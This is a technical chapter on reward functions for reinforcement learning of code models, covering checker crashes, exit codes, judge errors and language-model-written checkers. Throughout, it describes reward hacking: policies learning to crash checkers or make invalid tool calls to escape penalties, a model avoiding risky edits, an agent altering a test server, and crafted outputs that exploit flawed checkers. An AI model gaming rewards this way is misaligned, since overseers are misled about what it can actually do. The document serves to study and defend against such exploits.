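The checks described so far help only if the checker runs to the end and returns a verdict. A bug can crash it, a huge output can exhaust its memory, a slow search can run past the time limit, or the jury answer can turn out to be wrong. The training code must still assign the rollout a reward, and if nobody has chosen one for these cases, it may well be 1.

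If the submitted program crashes or runs out of time, it has failed to produce an answer, and the system can reject it. Scoring is harder when the judging itself fails.

### How a failure becomes full reward

The checker's result passes through several steps before it reaches the trainer, and a mistake at any of them can turn a failure into a pass. The checker process ends with an exit code, a wrapper converts that exit code into a verdict, the system collects the verdicts for all the tests, and a reward function reduces them to one number.

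In this constructed example, the mistake is in the wrapper:

```python
def passes(test):
    verdict = "correct"
    try:
        verdict = run_checker(test, timeout=30)
    except Exception:
        log("checker failed")
    return verdict == "correct"
```

If the checker crashes or runs out of time, Python jumps to the `except` block, `verdict` keeps its initial value, and the test passes. A program that can make the checker hang on every test gets full reward. Initializing `verdict` to `"judge error"` fixes the function. An exception handler that ends in `return True` has the same flaw, but it is easier to see.

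Open R1's reward code for mathematics deliberately gave the full reward of 1.0, whatever the model had written, when it could not parse the stored answer. *Fail to parse gold solution* (Lynnzake, 2025) quotes the code comment, "we reward 1 to skip this example". With GRPO this does skip the example, because giving every rollout the same reward makes every advantage zero. But it also inflates the average reward in the training log, as agulati18 pointed out in *Solution for Potential Inflation of Reward Metrics for Unparseable*. If a tenth of the stored answers can't be parsed and the model solves half of the other problems, the log shows 55% instead of 50%. In a training method that doesn't compare rollouts for the same problem, the constant reward could also reinforce whatever the model wrote.

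lewtun (2025), in *Fix accuracy reward for math*, replaced this reward in April 2025. In the training library TRL, the corresponding function now returns `None` for an unreadable stored answer, and the trainer skips the example.

Error codes can also count as passes. The evaluation code for APPS recorded −2 for a program that did not compile and −1 for one that crashed, in the same list as `True` and `False`. It then called NumPy's `np.all`, which treats every number except zero as true. Lightrun's *Computation of the accuracy scores when there are compilation and runtime errors* reproduces a 2022 GitHub issue whose example has four programs that don't compile. The code reported an average accuracy of −2.0 and a strict accuracy, the share of problems for which every test passed, of 1.0. If the strict score had been used as a training reward, any text that isn't valid Python would have received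 the maximum reward.

The version of this metric on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, counts a test as passed only if its result is greater than 0. If the process that runs the tests ends without a result, the code records −1 for every test, so none of them pass. But for a hypothetical problem with no tests, the list of results would be empty, and `np.all` would return true. Python's own `all` also returns true for an empty list, because the list contains no failure.

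Empty results can lead a checker to accept a wrong answer. SWE-bench's *Harness API* documents the grading code of a benchmark in which models fix bugs in real software. Each task has tests that fail before the fix and should pass after it. The code sorts these tests into successes and failures and computes the share of successes, which it sets to 1 if both lists are empty. According to a comment in the code, a patch that made the test runner skip all these tests would have left both lists empty and counted as a full solution. The code now treats a skipped test of this kind as a failure. It still allows tests that passed before the fix to be skipped, so a patch could hide a new bug by making the test runner skip the tests that would catch it.

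For six JavaScript projects, SWE-bench counts a test as passed unless the log marks it as failed, even if the test never ran. If the test browser had failed to launch, every test would have counted as passed, so the code now looks for a sign that the suite ran, such as a line reporting at least one passing test. It also rejects a log with no failures if the test command ended with an error status. Neither check compares the number of tests that ran with the number expected, so a run that stops early with a successful status could still pass.

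A reward function can avoid all of these mistakes by going through the list of expected tests and requiring an explicit acceptance for each:

```python
def reward(tests, verdicts):
    if "wrong" in verdicts.values():
        return 0.0
    if tests and all(verdicts.get(t) == "correct" for t in tests):
        return 1.0
    return resolve_judge_error(tests, verdicts)
```

Here `verdicts` maps each test to its verdict. A missing test, an unknown code or an empty test list can't produce a reward of 1, because none of them equals "correct".

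### Exit codes

Many systems accept an output if the checker exits with code 0, which is also the code any program returns when it finishes normally. HHSOJ's *Writing checkers*, from an online judge, says that for checkers written without testlib, 0 means accept, 7 means award the score that the checker has written to a file, and any other code means reject. Kattis uses 42 for a correct output and 43 for a wrong one. Any other code, "including 0!", means that the checker did not work properly, and the judging system must report this to the contest staff.

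The difference matters when something goes wrong:

| What happens to the checker | Exit code | HHSOJ | Kattis |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ends without giving a verdict | 0 | accepted | judge error |
| An uncaught exception stops it (Python or Java) | 1 | rejected | judge error |
| The shell can't find it | 127 | rejected | judge error |
| Linux kills it for using too much memory | 137 | rejected | judge error |

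The case in the top row is the dangerous one. For example, a Python checker might have one branch for "YES" and one for "NO", and call `sys.exit(1)` when it finds a fault. If the output is "MAYBE", neither branch runs, the script reaches its end, and Python returns 0. A checker that tests with `assert` can fail in the same way, because Python's `-O` option removes every `assert` and the checker then accepts everything.

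The other rows are safer for training, because the program gets no reward, but they hide the cause. If the checker is missing from one machine, every program judged there looks wrong.

Testlib's default exit codes are 0 for correct, 1 for wrong, 2 for a format error and 3 for a judge error. If a Python checker uses the same codes, a crash can look like a wrong answer, because an uncaught exception also exits with 1. The codes also depend on how testlib is compiled. In Mirzayanov's source, a build for the contest system ejudge returns 5 for wrong and 6 for a judge error, while a build for Contester returns 172 for correct. For a new training system, the codes 42 and 43 are a better choice, since few programs return them by accident.

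### How testlib assigns blame

An exit code is only useful if the checker chooses it correctly. Testlib bases the choice on which file contains the fault:

| Fault | In the submitted output | In the jury answer |
|---|---|---|
| File missing | wrong format | judge error |
| File ends too early | wrong format | judge error |
| Malformed number | wrong format | judge error |
| Number out of range | wrong answer | judge error |

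Each file has its own reader, which records which file it has open. When a check fails while the library is reading the test input or the jury answer, the library changes any verdict to a judge error. A missing test input seems to be an exception. The source code has no branch for it, so the library probably crashes when it tries to read from a file it never opened.

The library also catches a checker that ends without giving a verdict. It counts the calls to `quit`, and an object's destructor checks the count when the program ends. If the count is zero, the library reports a judge error with the message "Checker must end with quit or quitf call." The destructor runs only if the program ends normally, not after a memory fault or a forced kill, so the wrapper still has to treat unknown exit codes as judge errors.

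A program can get around the blame rule if the checker's author is careless. Testlib has functions that read many values at once, and a checker might use one like this:

```cpp
int count = ouf.readInt();
vector<int> items = ouf.readInts(count);
```

If the program prints −1 as the count, `readInts` reports a judge error, because the library treats a negative count as the checker author's mistake. The same happens for counts above 100 million. This verdict is wrong, because the fault is in the submitted output. Reading the count with `ouf.readInt(0, n)` fixes the problem, because the range check rejects the output before `readInts` runs.

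### Why dropping the rollout rewards crashes

In a contest, when the judge fails, a person repairs the problem and judges the program again. A training run has thousands of rollouts waiting, so it is easier to drop the affected one and continue, but this can treat a wrong answer that crashes the checker better than an ordinary failure. The dropped rollout gets no advantage value and so has no direct effect on the policy, whereas an ordinary failure can get a negative advantage, which makes the policy less likely to repeat it.

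Take a group of eight attempts of which two are correct. If the checker rejects the other six, each gets an advantage of about −0.58. Now suppose some of the six crash the checker, and the trainer drops them before it computes the advantages:

| Crashes dropped | Correct program | Rejected program | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | (none) |
| 1 | +1.58 | −0.63 | 0 |
| 3 | +1.22 | −0.82 | 0 |
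| 5 | +0.71 | −1.41 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | (none) | 0 |

Training lowers the probability of rejected programs but doesn't penalize crashes, so some of the lost probability goes to crashes. The difference between the two grows as crashes become more common, because the penalty is divided among fewer rejected programs. If every wrong program crashes the checker, only correct programs are left, so all the advantages are zero and the policy stops learning from the problem even though it fails three times out of four.

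The incentive appears only on problems that the policy sometimes solves. If none of the eight attempts is correct, rejected programs also get an advantage of zero, so a crash has no benefit.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a very similar problem in a commercial product. The company behind the code editor Cursor trains its model Composer on real use. Composer calls tools, for example to read files, and the team at first discarded examples in which the call was invalid. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

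The same model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it didn't write couldn't lower its reward. The team noticed that the model was making edits less often and changed the reward function. Dropping attempts on which the judge errors would create the same incentive, though neither case involved an output checker.

### The cost of zero reward

The alternative is to fail closed, which means giving no reward unless the checker finishes and explicitly accepts the answer. inclusionAI's code for checking mathematical answers does this by returning 0 after any exception. A crash then gets no more reward than a wrong answer, so the policy gains nothing by causing a crash.

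Giving zero reward when the checker fails penalizes correct programs for faults they didn't cause. Suppose four of eight attempts are correct, and a machine runs out of memory while checking one of the correct ones. That program gets an advantage of −0.77 instead of +1.00. Such losses are more common when a program must pass every test, because a single failed check is enough to lose the reward. If 0.1% of checker runs fail at random and a problem has 25 tests, about 2.5% of correct programs lose their reward. At a failure rate of 1%, about 22% do.

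Random checker failures mostly slow training, but many failures depend on the output. A checker with slightly too little memory fails on the longest outputs, which may well be the correct ones in the heaviest-path problem. This is a systematic error in Gupta and Joshi's sense, so the policy could learn to avoid long outputs.

Zero reward can even favour cheating when the test is wrong. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a defective training task in which the supplied web server accepted uploads only as a named form field, but the test sent the file as raw data and expected success. A solution that followed the instructions therefore got zero. If all the rollouts fail, the only loss is computing time. But if one rollout alters the server to satisfy the test, it gets all the positive advantage, and training makes the honest ones less likely.

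Even so, a score of zero is the right default when the submission could have caused the failure. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) uses this rule in a benchmark of 69 programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps on the same code. A step gets zero if the build fails, if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it declares, or if grading exceeds its time limit. Without this rule, an agent could pass by preventing the tests from running, because the grader builds and runs the agent's own code.

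Comparing against the declared number of cases closes the gap in SWE-bench. The time limit is harsher because a task counts as solved only if every step passes. The median task has eight steps, so if slow machines spoiled 1% of step gradings, about 8% of perfect attempts at an eight-step task would fail. In a benchmark, someone can rerun those attempts, but a training run has usually updated the policy before anyone could.

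An output checker is easier to protect, because the submitted program has finished before the checker starts. The program can leave only its output behind, provided that the system also stops any background processes. Zeng and colleagues terminate the agent's processes before computing the reward. Without this step, a program could use up the memory the checker needs and make its own failure look like a machine fault.

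### Deciding by whose data caused the failure

Neither zero reward nor dropping suits every judge error. A sensible rule is to give zero when the submitted output caused the failure, and to remove the problem for every rollout when the test or the checker did. The system can usually find out which it was:

1. If the checker has rejected the program on any test, give zero and ignore judge errors on other tests.
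2. Otherwise, run the failed check again on another machine with the same three files. If it now finishes, use that verdict.
3. If it fails again, run the checker with the jury answer in place of the submitted output.
4. If that fails too, remove the problem's whole group from the update, and keep the problem out of training until someone has repaired it.
5. If the jury answer passes, the submitted output triggered the failure. Give zero, and save the output for whoever maintains the checker.

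The order of the verdicts in step 1 differs from contest practice. When Kattis combines the results of several tests by taking the worst one, a judge error counts as worse than a wrong answer. This works in a contest because the staff will judge the program again. In training, it would let a program that gives a wrong answer on one test escape the penalty by crashing the checker on another.

Rerunning the check takes little compute and removes most random faults. If each run has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, two runs in a row will both fail once in a million times. Step 4 is safe because the cause of the failure doesn't depend on what any rollout printed, so no program can gain from it. For the same reason, returning `None`, as TRL does, is reasonable when the stored answer is unreadable, but it would be a mistake when a model's answer crashes the parser.

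The test with the jury answer is worth running on every problem before training starts. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) gave four widely used verifiers for mathematical answers the reference answers themselves. On identical inputs, the verifiers' acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%.

Step 5 can give zero to a correct output that triggers a bug in the checker, for example when a long but valid path exceeds Python's recursion limit. This false rejection continues until someone repairs the checker. Dropping the rollout would avoid it, but any wrong output that triggers the bug would then avoid a zero too.

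The checker should return a separate code when a program finds a better answer than the jury's. Otherwise step 5 would give the program zero, because the jury's answer passes when the checker compares it with itself. When the checker returns this code, the system should withdraw the problem until a person has looked at it. Dropping only the one rollout would be risky, because a checker with a missing check can also report a "better" answer when the output is invalid.

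The system should also avoid guessing the cause of a failure from text that the judged program can write. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers tools for evaluating agents, includes instructions for labelling failed attempts. They distinguish agent timeouts from verifier timeouts and list messages such as "Connection refused" as signs of a broken environment. This works well for studying failures afterwards, but if a trainer dropped every rollout whose log contained such a message, a program could escape the penalty by printing it.

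### When to stop the run

Some faults affect too many problems to handle one at a time. With 64 problems, eight rollouts each and 25 tests, a training step makes 12,800 checker runs. At a failure rate of 0.01%, one or two would fail per step. If the number suddenly reaches several hundred, a software update has probably broken the checkers or the machines, and the trainer should pause before the next policy update. It can test for such a fault by running the checkers on a few stored jury answers. If those still pass, the policy may have learned to print something that breaks a checker, and the saved outputs should show what it is.

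The log has to record rejections, crashes and timeouts separately to show such a change. Xin separated rejections from failures to run and found that verifiers with similar error rates failed for opposite reasons, so a single error rate would not have shown what to repair.

*VerifierBench* (2026), which tests verifiers that language models write for agent tasks, includes an example of how much the handling of timeouts matters. On one task with 15 cases, the verifier written by Kimi K3 judged nine correctly and timed out on the other six, which were one correct solution and five wrong ones. The verifier would be right on 14 of the 15 cases if timeouts counted as rejections, but on only ten if they counted as acceptances, because it would then accept all five wrong solutions.

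An ordinary rejection can also hide a judge error. On another task, GPT-5.6-sol wrote a verifier that expected structured data where the correct solutions supplied a plain user name. It returned "fail" for all nine correct solutions before checking any of their results. If it had reported that it couldn't read its input, the log would have shown a problem with the verifier instead of nine apparently wrong solutions.

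## Checkers written by language models

Contest sites such as Codeforces publish their problems but keep their test data private, including the checkers. When a problem has several correct answers, anyone building a training set from these problems can drop the problem, hire an expert to write a checker, or have a language model write one.

### Dropping the problem or hiring an expert

Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, excluded problems with more than one valid answer from TestCase-Eval, a benchmark of 500 Codeforces problems. In one of their examples, the input lists the lengths of some sticks, and the program must output four that form an isosceles trapezoid, or −1 if no four do. When there are many sticks, many choices can be valid. They also ran ten correct human solutions to each remaining problem and required identical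 outputs. This test is easy to run, but it can miss a problem with several valid answers if all ten solutions use the same algorithm.

Dropping problems works well for a benchmark, which needs only a few hundred. It does more harm in training, because many of the dropped problems ask for a construction, so the policy gets little practice at constructing things. In Zheng and colleagues' training set of 26,000 problems, a language model marked about 2,800 (roughly 11%) as needing a checker.

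Experts write the most trustworthy checkers, and the benchmark AetherCode uses human-written ones for its contest problems. But writing them is slow. If each checker takes an hour to write and test, 2,800 of them would take one person about a year and a half. That is a serious expense for a research group but a small one compared with a large training run, so it may be worth paying for at least the problems that come up most often.

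### Five ways to generate and test a checker

Most teams have a language model write the checkers. Their pipelines differ mainly in how they test the checkers, and a checker that accepts every output would pass some of these tests.

Wang and colleagues generated checkers for CodeContests+ in these steps:

1. A model reads the problem statement and decides whether the problem has several correct answers.
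2. If it has only one, the model picks a pre-written checker from a list. The list covers integers, decimals (with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹), yes-or-no answers, general tokens and a few other formats.
3. If it has several, the model writes a C++ checker with testlib.
4. The pipeline runs the checker on the sample from the problem statement, with the sample output as both the submitted output and the jury answer. If the checker rejects it, the model gets the result and tries again.

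The pre-written checkers give the model fewer chances to make mistakes, although it can still pick too loose a tolerance. Testlib also supplies the check for leftover text. But the test in step 4 contains no wrong output, so it can reveal only false rejections, and a checker that accepts everything would pass it. Wang and colleagues chose this test because most of the mistakes they saw were false rejections.

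One of the published generated checkers, for Codeforces problem 152E, has a flaw that this test can't find. The problem gives a grid with a number of flowers in each square and marks some squares as important. The program must cover the important squares with concrete and connect them through other concrete squares, while destroying as few flowers as possible. It prints the number of flowers destroyed and a map with an X for each concrete square. The checker adds up the flowers under the concrete and compares the sum with the printed number. It then returns "wrong answer" if the number is higher than the jury's and "fail" if it is lower. It does all this before checking that the concrete covers and connects the important squares.

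A program can therefore print 0 and a map with no concrete. The sum matches the printed number and 0 is lower than the jury's number, so the checker returns a judge error on every test. The checker never accepts the output, but if the trainer drops rollouts with judge errors, the program avoids the penalty for a wrong answer. If the trainer withdraws any problem on which a program seems to beat the jury, one such program removes this problem from training. Moving the comparison with the jury's number to the end of the checker fixes the flaw.

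*Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added a second pass by a language model. In the first pass, the model decides whether the problem needs a checker and fills in a Python function that returns true or false. In the second, a model gets the problem and the finished code and looks for mistakes. It is prompted to check whether the code handles boundary cases, follows the problem statement strictly and returns false for illegal output. If it finds a fault, it writes a corrected version. Fu and colleagues report that most changes made the validity checks stricter or the numerical tolerance more reasonable.

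Those changes are encouraging because missing validity checks are a common cause of false acceptances. But a reviewing model only reads the code, so it can miss a flaw that running the checker once on a wrong output would reveal.

Their Python template may also fail on long outputs. It takes the test input, the submitted output and the jury answer as command-line arguments, and the variable names suggest that each argument is the text itself instead of a file name. Linux normally refuses to start a program if a single argument is longer than about 128 KB, and a correct path through 200,000 vertices could be ten times as long. A policy could also print too much on purpose to prevent the checker from starting, so the system that runs the checker has to reject the output when this happens.

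*AutoCode* also tests its checkers on wrong outputs. A model first writes 40 cases, each with a test input, a plausible output that may contain mistakes, the reference solution's output and the verdict a checker should return. The model then writes three candidate checkers, and the pipeline keeps the one that gets the most verdicts right. A checker that accepts everything would do badly if enough of the 40 outputs are wrong. However, the chosen checker only has to score higher than the other two, so one with 34 correct verdicts could be kept.

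For interactive problems, *AutoCode* gets its wrong examples by running altered copies of the reference solution. A model makes small changes, such as replacing < with ≤ or leaving out a check. The pipeline keeps the interactor that accepts the original solution and rejects the largest number of altered copies. The same idea would work for ordinary checkers, though an altered program can still print a correct output on many tests.

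Zheng and colleagues' pipeline, ScaleBox, also tests whether each checker accepts the reference solution and rejects an empty output or one known to be wrong. The model writes the checker in Python for the new problem, using a prompt that contains an example problem with a finished checker. If the checker fails either test, the model writes another.

How much the second test catches depends on the wrong output. The prompt's template already includes a test for empty output, so almost any checker built from it would pass on an empty file. A known-wrong output is better, but it can still miss a serious error. In ScaleBox, the file called `answer.txt` holds the submitted output and `stdout.txt` holds the reference output, which is easy to mix up because contest checkers usually call the jury's file the answer. Suppose the model swaps the two in a checker for the path problem. The checker then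 carefully validates the jury's path and takes only the weight from the submitted output:

| Submitted output | Correct verdict | Verdict with the files swapped |
|---|---|---|
| `8 3 1 3 4` | accepted | accepted |
| empty | rejected | rejected |
| `6 3 1 2 4` | rejected | rejected |
| `8 2 1 4` | rejected | accepted |

The swapped checker judges the first three outputs correctly, so it would pass both tests if the known-wrong output were the third. To expose the error, the known-wrong output must have the right weight.

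ScaleBox runs the checker only if a simpler comparison with the reference output fails, which saves time. The simpler comparison ignores some white space and allows a tolerance for decimals, so it could accept a slightly wrong decimal that the checker would have rejected.

In *Solvita*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) instructed the model writing the checkers not to use the jury answer. Their system solves contest problems without changing the model's weights, and it uses the checkers to prepare tests for its own programs. If a problem has one correct answer, the checker computes it by brute force. If it has several, the checker tests whether the output meets every condition in the problem statement.

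A checker of this kind can't inherit a mistake from the jury's solution. For the path problem, it could list all the simple paths in a graph with ten vertices and find the heaviest, but it would run out of time on a large graph. The prompt also warns the model not to reject large inputs just because brute force would be slow. A model might respond by writing a checker that tests only whether the path is valid, which would accept any valid path regardless of its weight.

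Solvita tests a checker as part of a larger test. A model writes a reference solver, which must reproduce the sample outputs, and the system runs it on newly generated inputs. The checker then judges each output. The system keeps the test set if the share of accepted outputs is high enough and, for a problem with several answers, if a custom checker judged at least some of those outputs. A checker that accepts everything would bring the share to 100%.

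| Pipeline | Uses the jury answer | Must accept | Must reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | yes | the sample output | nothing |
| Fu and colleagues | yes | nothing (a model reviews the code) | nothing |
| *AutoCode* | yes | correct outputs among 40 model-written cases | wrong outputs among the same cases |
| Zheng and colleagues | yes | the reference solution | an empty or known-wrong output |
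| Li and colleagues | no | most outputs of a model-written solver | nothing |

Real contest submissions are a possible source of wrong outputs, but their labels apply to whole programs. As Yang and colleagues describe, Codeforces reports where a submission failed, for example "Wrong answer on test 5". That program passed the first four tests and may also print correct outputs on many newly generated inputs, so anyone who needs a known-wrong output has to confirm separately that the output is wrong.

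### Measured accuracy

Zheng and colleagues compared generated checkers with human-written ones on 27 AetherCode problems that need non-trivial checking. They used 269 correct submissions and 260 incorrect ones, about ten of each per problem. The last column is calculated from the TNR:

| Model that wrote the checkers | TPR | TNR | Wrong submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.3% | 86.5% | 35 of 260 |
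| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.3% | 88.5% | 30 of 260 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.0% | 86.5% | 35 of 260 |
| Qwen3-235B | 90.3% | 84.2% | 41 of 260 |

The differences in TNR are too small to rank the models. All four date from 2025, and newer models may well write better checkers.

A TNR of 86.5% sounds fairly good, but its effect depends on how many of the policy's programs are correct. If p is the share of correct programs, the share of accepted programs that are wrong is

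$$\frac{(1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}{p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}$$

Take 1,000 rollouts, of which 100 are correct. With GPT-5.2's rates, the checkers accept about 96 of the correct programs and about 122 of the 900 wrong ones. So about 56% of the accepted programs are wrong. The same calculation for other shares gives:

| Rollouts that are correct | Accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12% |
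| 30% | 25% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 1% | 93% |

The test had nearly equal numbers of correct and incorrect submissions, so it resembles the first row. Training on hard problems is closer to the last two rows. If a tenth of the rollouts are correct, the checkers would need a TNR of about 98.8% to bring wrong programs down to 10% of those they accept.

This calculation is only a rough guide, partly because the sample is small. If the errors were independent, the true TNR could be from about 82% to 90%. The range is probably wider, because all the submissions for one problem go through the same checker, so the errors probably aren't independent.

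How the errors cluster also matters for training. The 35 wrong acceptances could be spread evenly over the 27 problems, or come from about four checkers that accept everything while the other 23 make no mistakes. The 56% would be about the same in both cases. But under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a checker that accepts everything, so such a checker only wastes computing time. A checker that accepts only one kind of wrong output is worse, because the policy can learn to produce that kind of output.

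There is some reason to suspect systematic errors here. Zheng and colleagues scored whole submissions, and a wrong submission usually gives wrong outputs on several tests. Random errors rarely let such a submission through, so the errors that remain at the level of whole submissions are more likely to be ones that a checker repeats from test to test. (Some could also come from submissions that go wrong on only one test.)

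The policy's wrong programs may also differ from the wrong submissions in the test. Many will crash or run out of time, especially early in training, and the system rejects those without the checker. This would make the true share lower than 56%.

Fu and colleagues used a less demanding test. They took 700 problems that need a checker and counted a checker as valid if it passed more than 95% of 100 test cases. The first pass produced 334 valid checkers (48%), and the second raised the total to 426 (61%). Fu and colleagues don't mention any wrong outputs among the test cases. If there were none, a checker that accepts everything would count as valid, and the 61% would be weak evidence about false acceptances.

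The checker's accuracy also affects their tests, because they keep a generated test input only if two known-correct solutions agree on it. When a problem has several correct answers, the checker apparently has to decide whether the solutions agree, so a checker that is too lenient would let invalid inputs into the test set.

*AutoCode* reports much better figures. Tested on programs that language models wrote for 720 recent Codeforces problems, it accepted 1.3% of the incorrect programs and rejected 1.2% of the correct ones. At those rates, if a tenth of the rollouts were correct, about 11% of accepted programs would be wrong. But the figures are for complete test sets, and most Codeforces problems have only one correct answer, so they are weak evidence of how well the custom checkers work. When the team turned off the selection of validators (programs that check test inputs) or checkers,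 the rate of false rejections rose from 1.2% to 1.3% or 1.4%. The margin of error is 0.3 points, so the rise could easily be chance.

### Why these rates don't cover exploits

The submissions in these tests rarely contain the odd outputs that a policy may learn to print. For example, hardly any contestant would print 0 and an empty map for the concrete problem.

If a checker accepts `nan` but rejects 99% of other wrong programs, its true negative rate (TNR) is 98.9% when one wrong program in 1,000 prints `nan` and 49.5% when half of them do. Using a larger sample of contest submissions would only make the estimate of the first figure more precise.

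Even if none of the 260 wrong submissions in a test triggers a particular flaw, up to about 1.2% of similar submissions could still trigger it. That would be rare enough to ignore in a contest, but a policy that samples thousands of programs in each training step would trigger the flaw many times.

Generated checkers also tend to share flaws, because one prompt produces thousands of them. ScaleBox's template splits the output into lines and seems to have no check for leftover text. A model that fills it in for the path problem may well read the lines it needs and ignore the rest. An exploit that works on one problem could then work on others. Checkers written with testlib avoid this gap, which is a good reason to ask the model for testlib code even if the rest of the training system is in Python.

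A better test therefore needs outputs designed to fool the checker. *CodeHacker* uses a language model to generate them, in a loop that also repairs the checker.

### When similar models write the checker and the solutions

If the checker's author and the policy misread a problem in the same way, the checker can accept the policy's wrong answers. The earlier problem, for example, gives the list 3, 5, 8, 11 and asks for two different positions whose values add up to 16. A model that overlooks the word "different" may write a program that prints `2 2`, since 8 + 8 = 16. If a similar model wrote the checker and overlooked the same word, the checker will accept this output. The checker might therefore accept many of this policy's wrong answers even if it accepts few wrong human submissions.

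Having the same model do more work may not catch the mistake. If the model also writes the 40 test cases, as in *AutoCode*, it may label `2 2` as correct, and the pipeline will then prefer the checker with the mistake. A second pass by the model can miss the same word. By default, Solvita uses one model to write the solution, the reference solver, the input generator and the checker. The main evidence from outside the model is the sample outputs in the problem statement, which expose a misreading only if it changes the answer to a sample.

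None of the five studies measured how often this happens, but *AutoCode* did compare how human experts and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, rated the quality of newly generated problems. The two models' ratings had a correlation of 0.72, about the same as the 0.71 among the experts, but the correlation between o3 and the experts was only 0.07. So two models can agree closely with each other and hardly at all with people. This is weak evidence about checkers, because whether a problem is good is much more a matter of taste than whether an output is correct.

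It would be fairly easy to measure directly whether a model's checkers accept more of its own wrong programs than of other models'. Several models could each write both solutions and checkers for problems that already have human-written checkers, such as the 27 from AetherCode. Until someone does this, it seems sensible to have the checkers written by a different model family from the one writing the solutions. Zheng and colleagues did so in their training experiment, where DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the checkers and the policy was Qwen3-8B. However, different families learn from much of the same text, so this may reduce shared mistakes without removing them.

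### Training with imperfect checkers

Despite these errors, the generated checkers worked better than exact comparison in Zheng and colleagues' training experiment, which used GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. The table shows the share of correct single attempts on two versions of LiveCodeBench:

| Training problems | Reward | Version 5 (279 problems) | Version 6 (170 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
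| none | none | 25.09% | 27.21% |
| 1,200 | exact comparison | 27.24% | 27.94% |
| 1,200 | generated checkers | 33.15% | 32.35% |
| 26,000 | exact comparison | 37.19% | 34.12% |
| 26,000 | generated checkers | 38.17% | 36.03% |

On the smaller set, the checkers had a clear lead on both versions. The versions cover overlapping dates, so the two results aren't fully independent, but a gap of this size probably reflects a real improvement.

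The error rates help explain it. In the AetherCode test, DeepSeek-V3.2's checkers accepted 90.0% of correct submissions and 13.5% of wrong ones, so a correct program was nearly seven times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one. This gives a value of about 0.77 for the index J from Rad and colleagues, well above zero, where training stops helping. On a hard problem, the policy can still improve even if most of the accepted programs are wrong, as long as it can't find a kind of wrong program that the checkers reliably accept.

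Zheng and colleagues chose these 1,200 problems because the reference solutions failed exact comparison but passed the generated checkers. Under exact comparison, a correct program would earn a reward only if it happened to print the stored output on every test. The experiment therefore compares the checkers with a reward that is nearly useless on this set, and it leaves out problems on which the checkers wrongly rejected the reference solution.

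The policy may also have exploited some of the checkers without anyone noticing. LiveCodeBench uses new problems and its own tests, so it would reveal a general collapse in performance, but not an exploit that the policy uses only on a few training problems.

The larger training set is closer to most teams' situation, and the checkers' lead there was small. Zheng and colleagues didn't try dropping the 2,800 problems that need a checker. But under GRPO, a problem has no effect on the policy if exact comparison rejects every rollout, so their exact-comparison run probably had nearly the same effect as dropping the worst affected problems. If so, one to two points is a rough estimate of what the generated checkers add over leaving those problems out. A team with plenty of other problems could reasonably keep only its most thoroughly tested checkers and drop the problems that depend on the others.

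## Auditing a checker with adversarial outputs

A thorough test of a checker runs it on wrong outputs designed to get past it, and on unusual correct outputs that it might reject. The two outputs that ScaleBox tries on each new checker are a start, but a full audit needs many more. The steps, in order, are:

1. Write down exactly which outputs are correct.
2. Collect correct and incorrect outputs, and label each with the verdict it should get.
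3. Run the checker on all of them.
4. Compare it with a strict reference checker (a second, more demanding checker) on a much larger set of outputs.
5. Repair the checker.
6. Run it on new cases that played no part in the repair.
7. Keep all the cases, and rerun them whenever the checker changes.

### Writing the specification first

ICPC's *Judging Guidelines* (2026) list the work on a new contest problem in a similar order. Judges specify the problem in detail, write complete solutions, including alternative ones, and then write the program that verifies outputs. If the checker already exists, the auditor should write the specification from the problem statement alone, because someone who reads the checker's code first can easily mistake its behavior for the problem's rules.

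The output rules suggested earlier for the path problem require the weight, the number of vertices and "the vertices in order", but they don't specify which end of the path comes first. The edges have no direction, so `8 3 4 3 1` describes the same path as `8 3 1 3 4`, read backwards. Two careful people could write different checkers, one that accepts the reversed path and one that rejects it. Adding "from start to finish" to the problem statement makes the reversed path a wrong output.

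### Thirteen outputs for one graph

To test whether the checker is too strict, the audit needs a graph with more than one correct answer. If edge 2-4 weighs 4 instead of 2, the paths 1-2-4 and 1-3-4 both weigh 8, and the direct edge still weighs 4. The jury answer is `8 3 1 3 4`.

Suppose this is the draft checker:

```python
tokens = open(output_file).read().split()
weight = float(tokens[0])
count = int(tokens[1])
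path = [int(t) for t in tokens[2:2 + count]]
if path[0] != start or path[-1] != finish:
    reject("wrong endpoints")
total = sum(w[a][b] for a, b in zip(path, path[1:]))
if abs(weight - total) > 1e-6:
    reject("printed weight differs from the path's")
if total < jury_weight:
    reject("a heavier path exists")
accept()
```

Here `w` is a table of edge weights with five rows and five columns, numbered from 0, and it holds 0 wherever the graph has no edge. The code looks reasonable, and it does check the endpoints and both weights. Tracing it by hand gives these results:

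| Submitted output | Expected | Draft | Flaw that the case can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| `8 3 1 3 4` | accept | accept | rejects even the jury's path |
| `8 3 1 2 4` | accept | accept | accepts only the stored path |
| `8 3 1 2 4`, one number per line, then a blank line | accept | accept | expects a fixed layout |
| nothing | reject | crash | can't handle missing tokens |
| `8 3 1 3 4 8 3 1 2 4` | reject | accept | ignores text after the answer |
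| `8 2 1 4` | reject | reject | trusts the printed weight |
| `4 2 1 4` | reject | reject | never compares with the jury's weight |
| `8 2 1 3 4` | reject | reject | ignores the vertex count |
| `8 3 1 4 2` | reject | reject | doesn't check where the path ends |
| `9 4 1 3 2 4` | reject | accept | treats a missing edge as one of weight 0 |
| `10 4 1 4 3 4` | reject | accept | allows repeated vertices |
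| `8 3 1 -2 4` | reject | accept | uses unchecked numbers as list positions |
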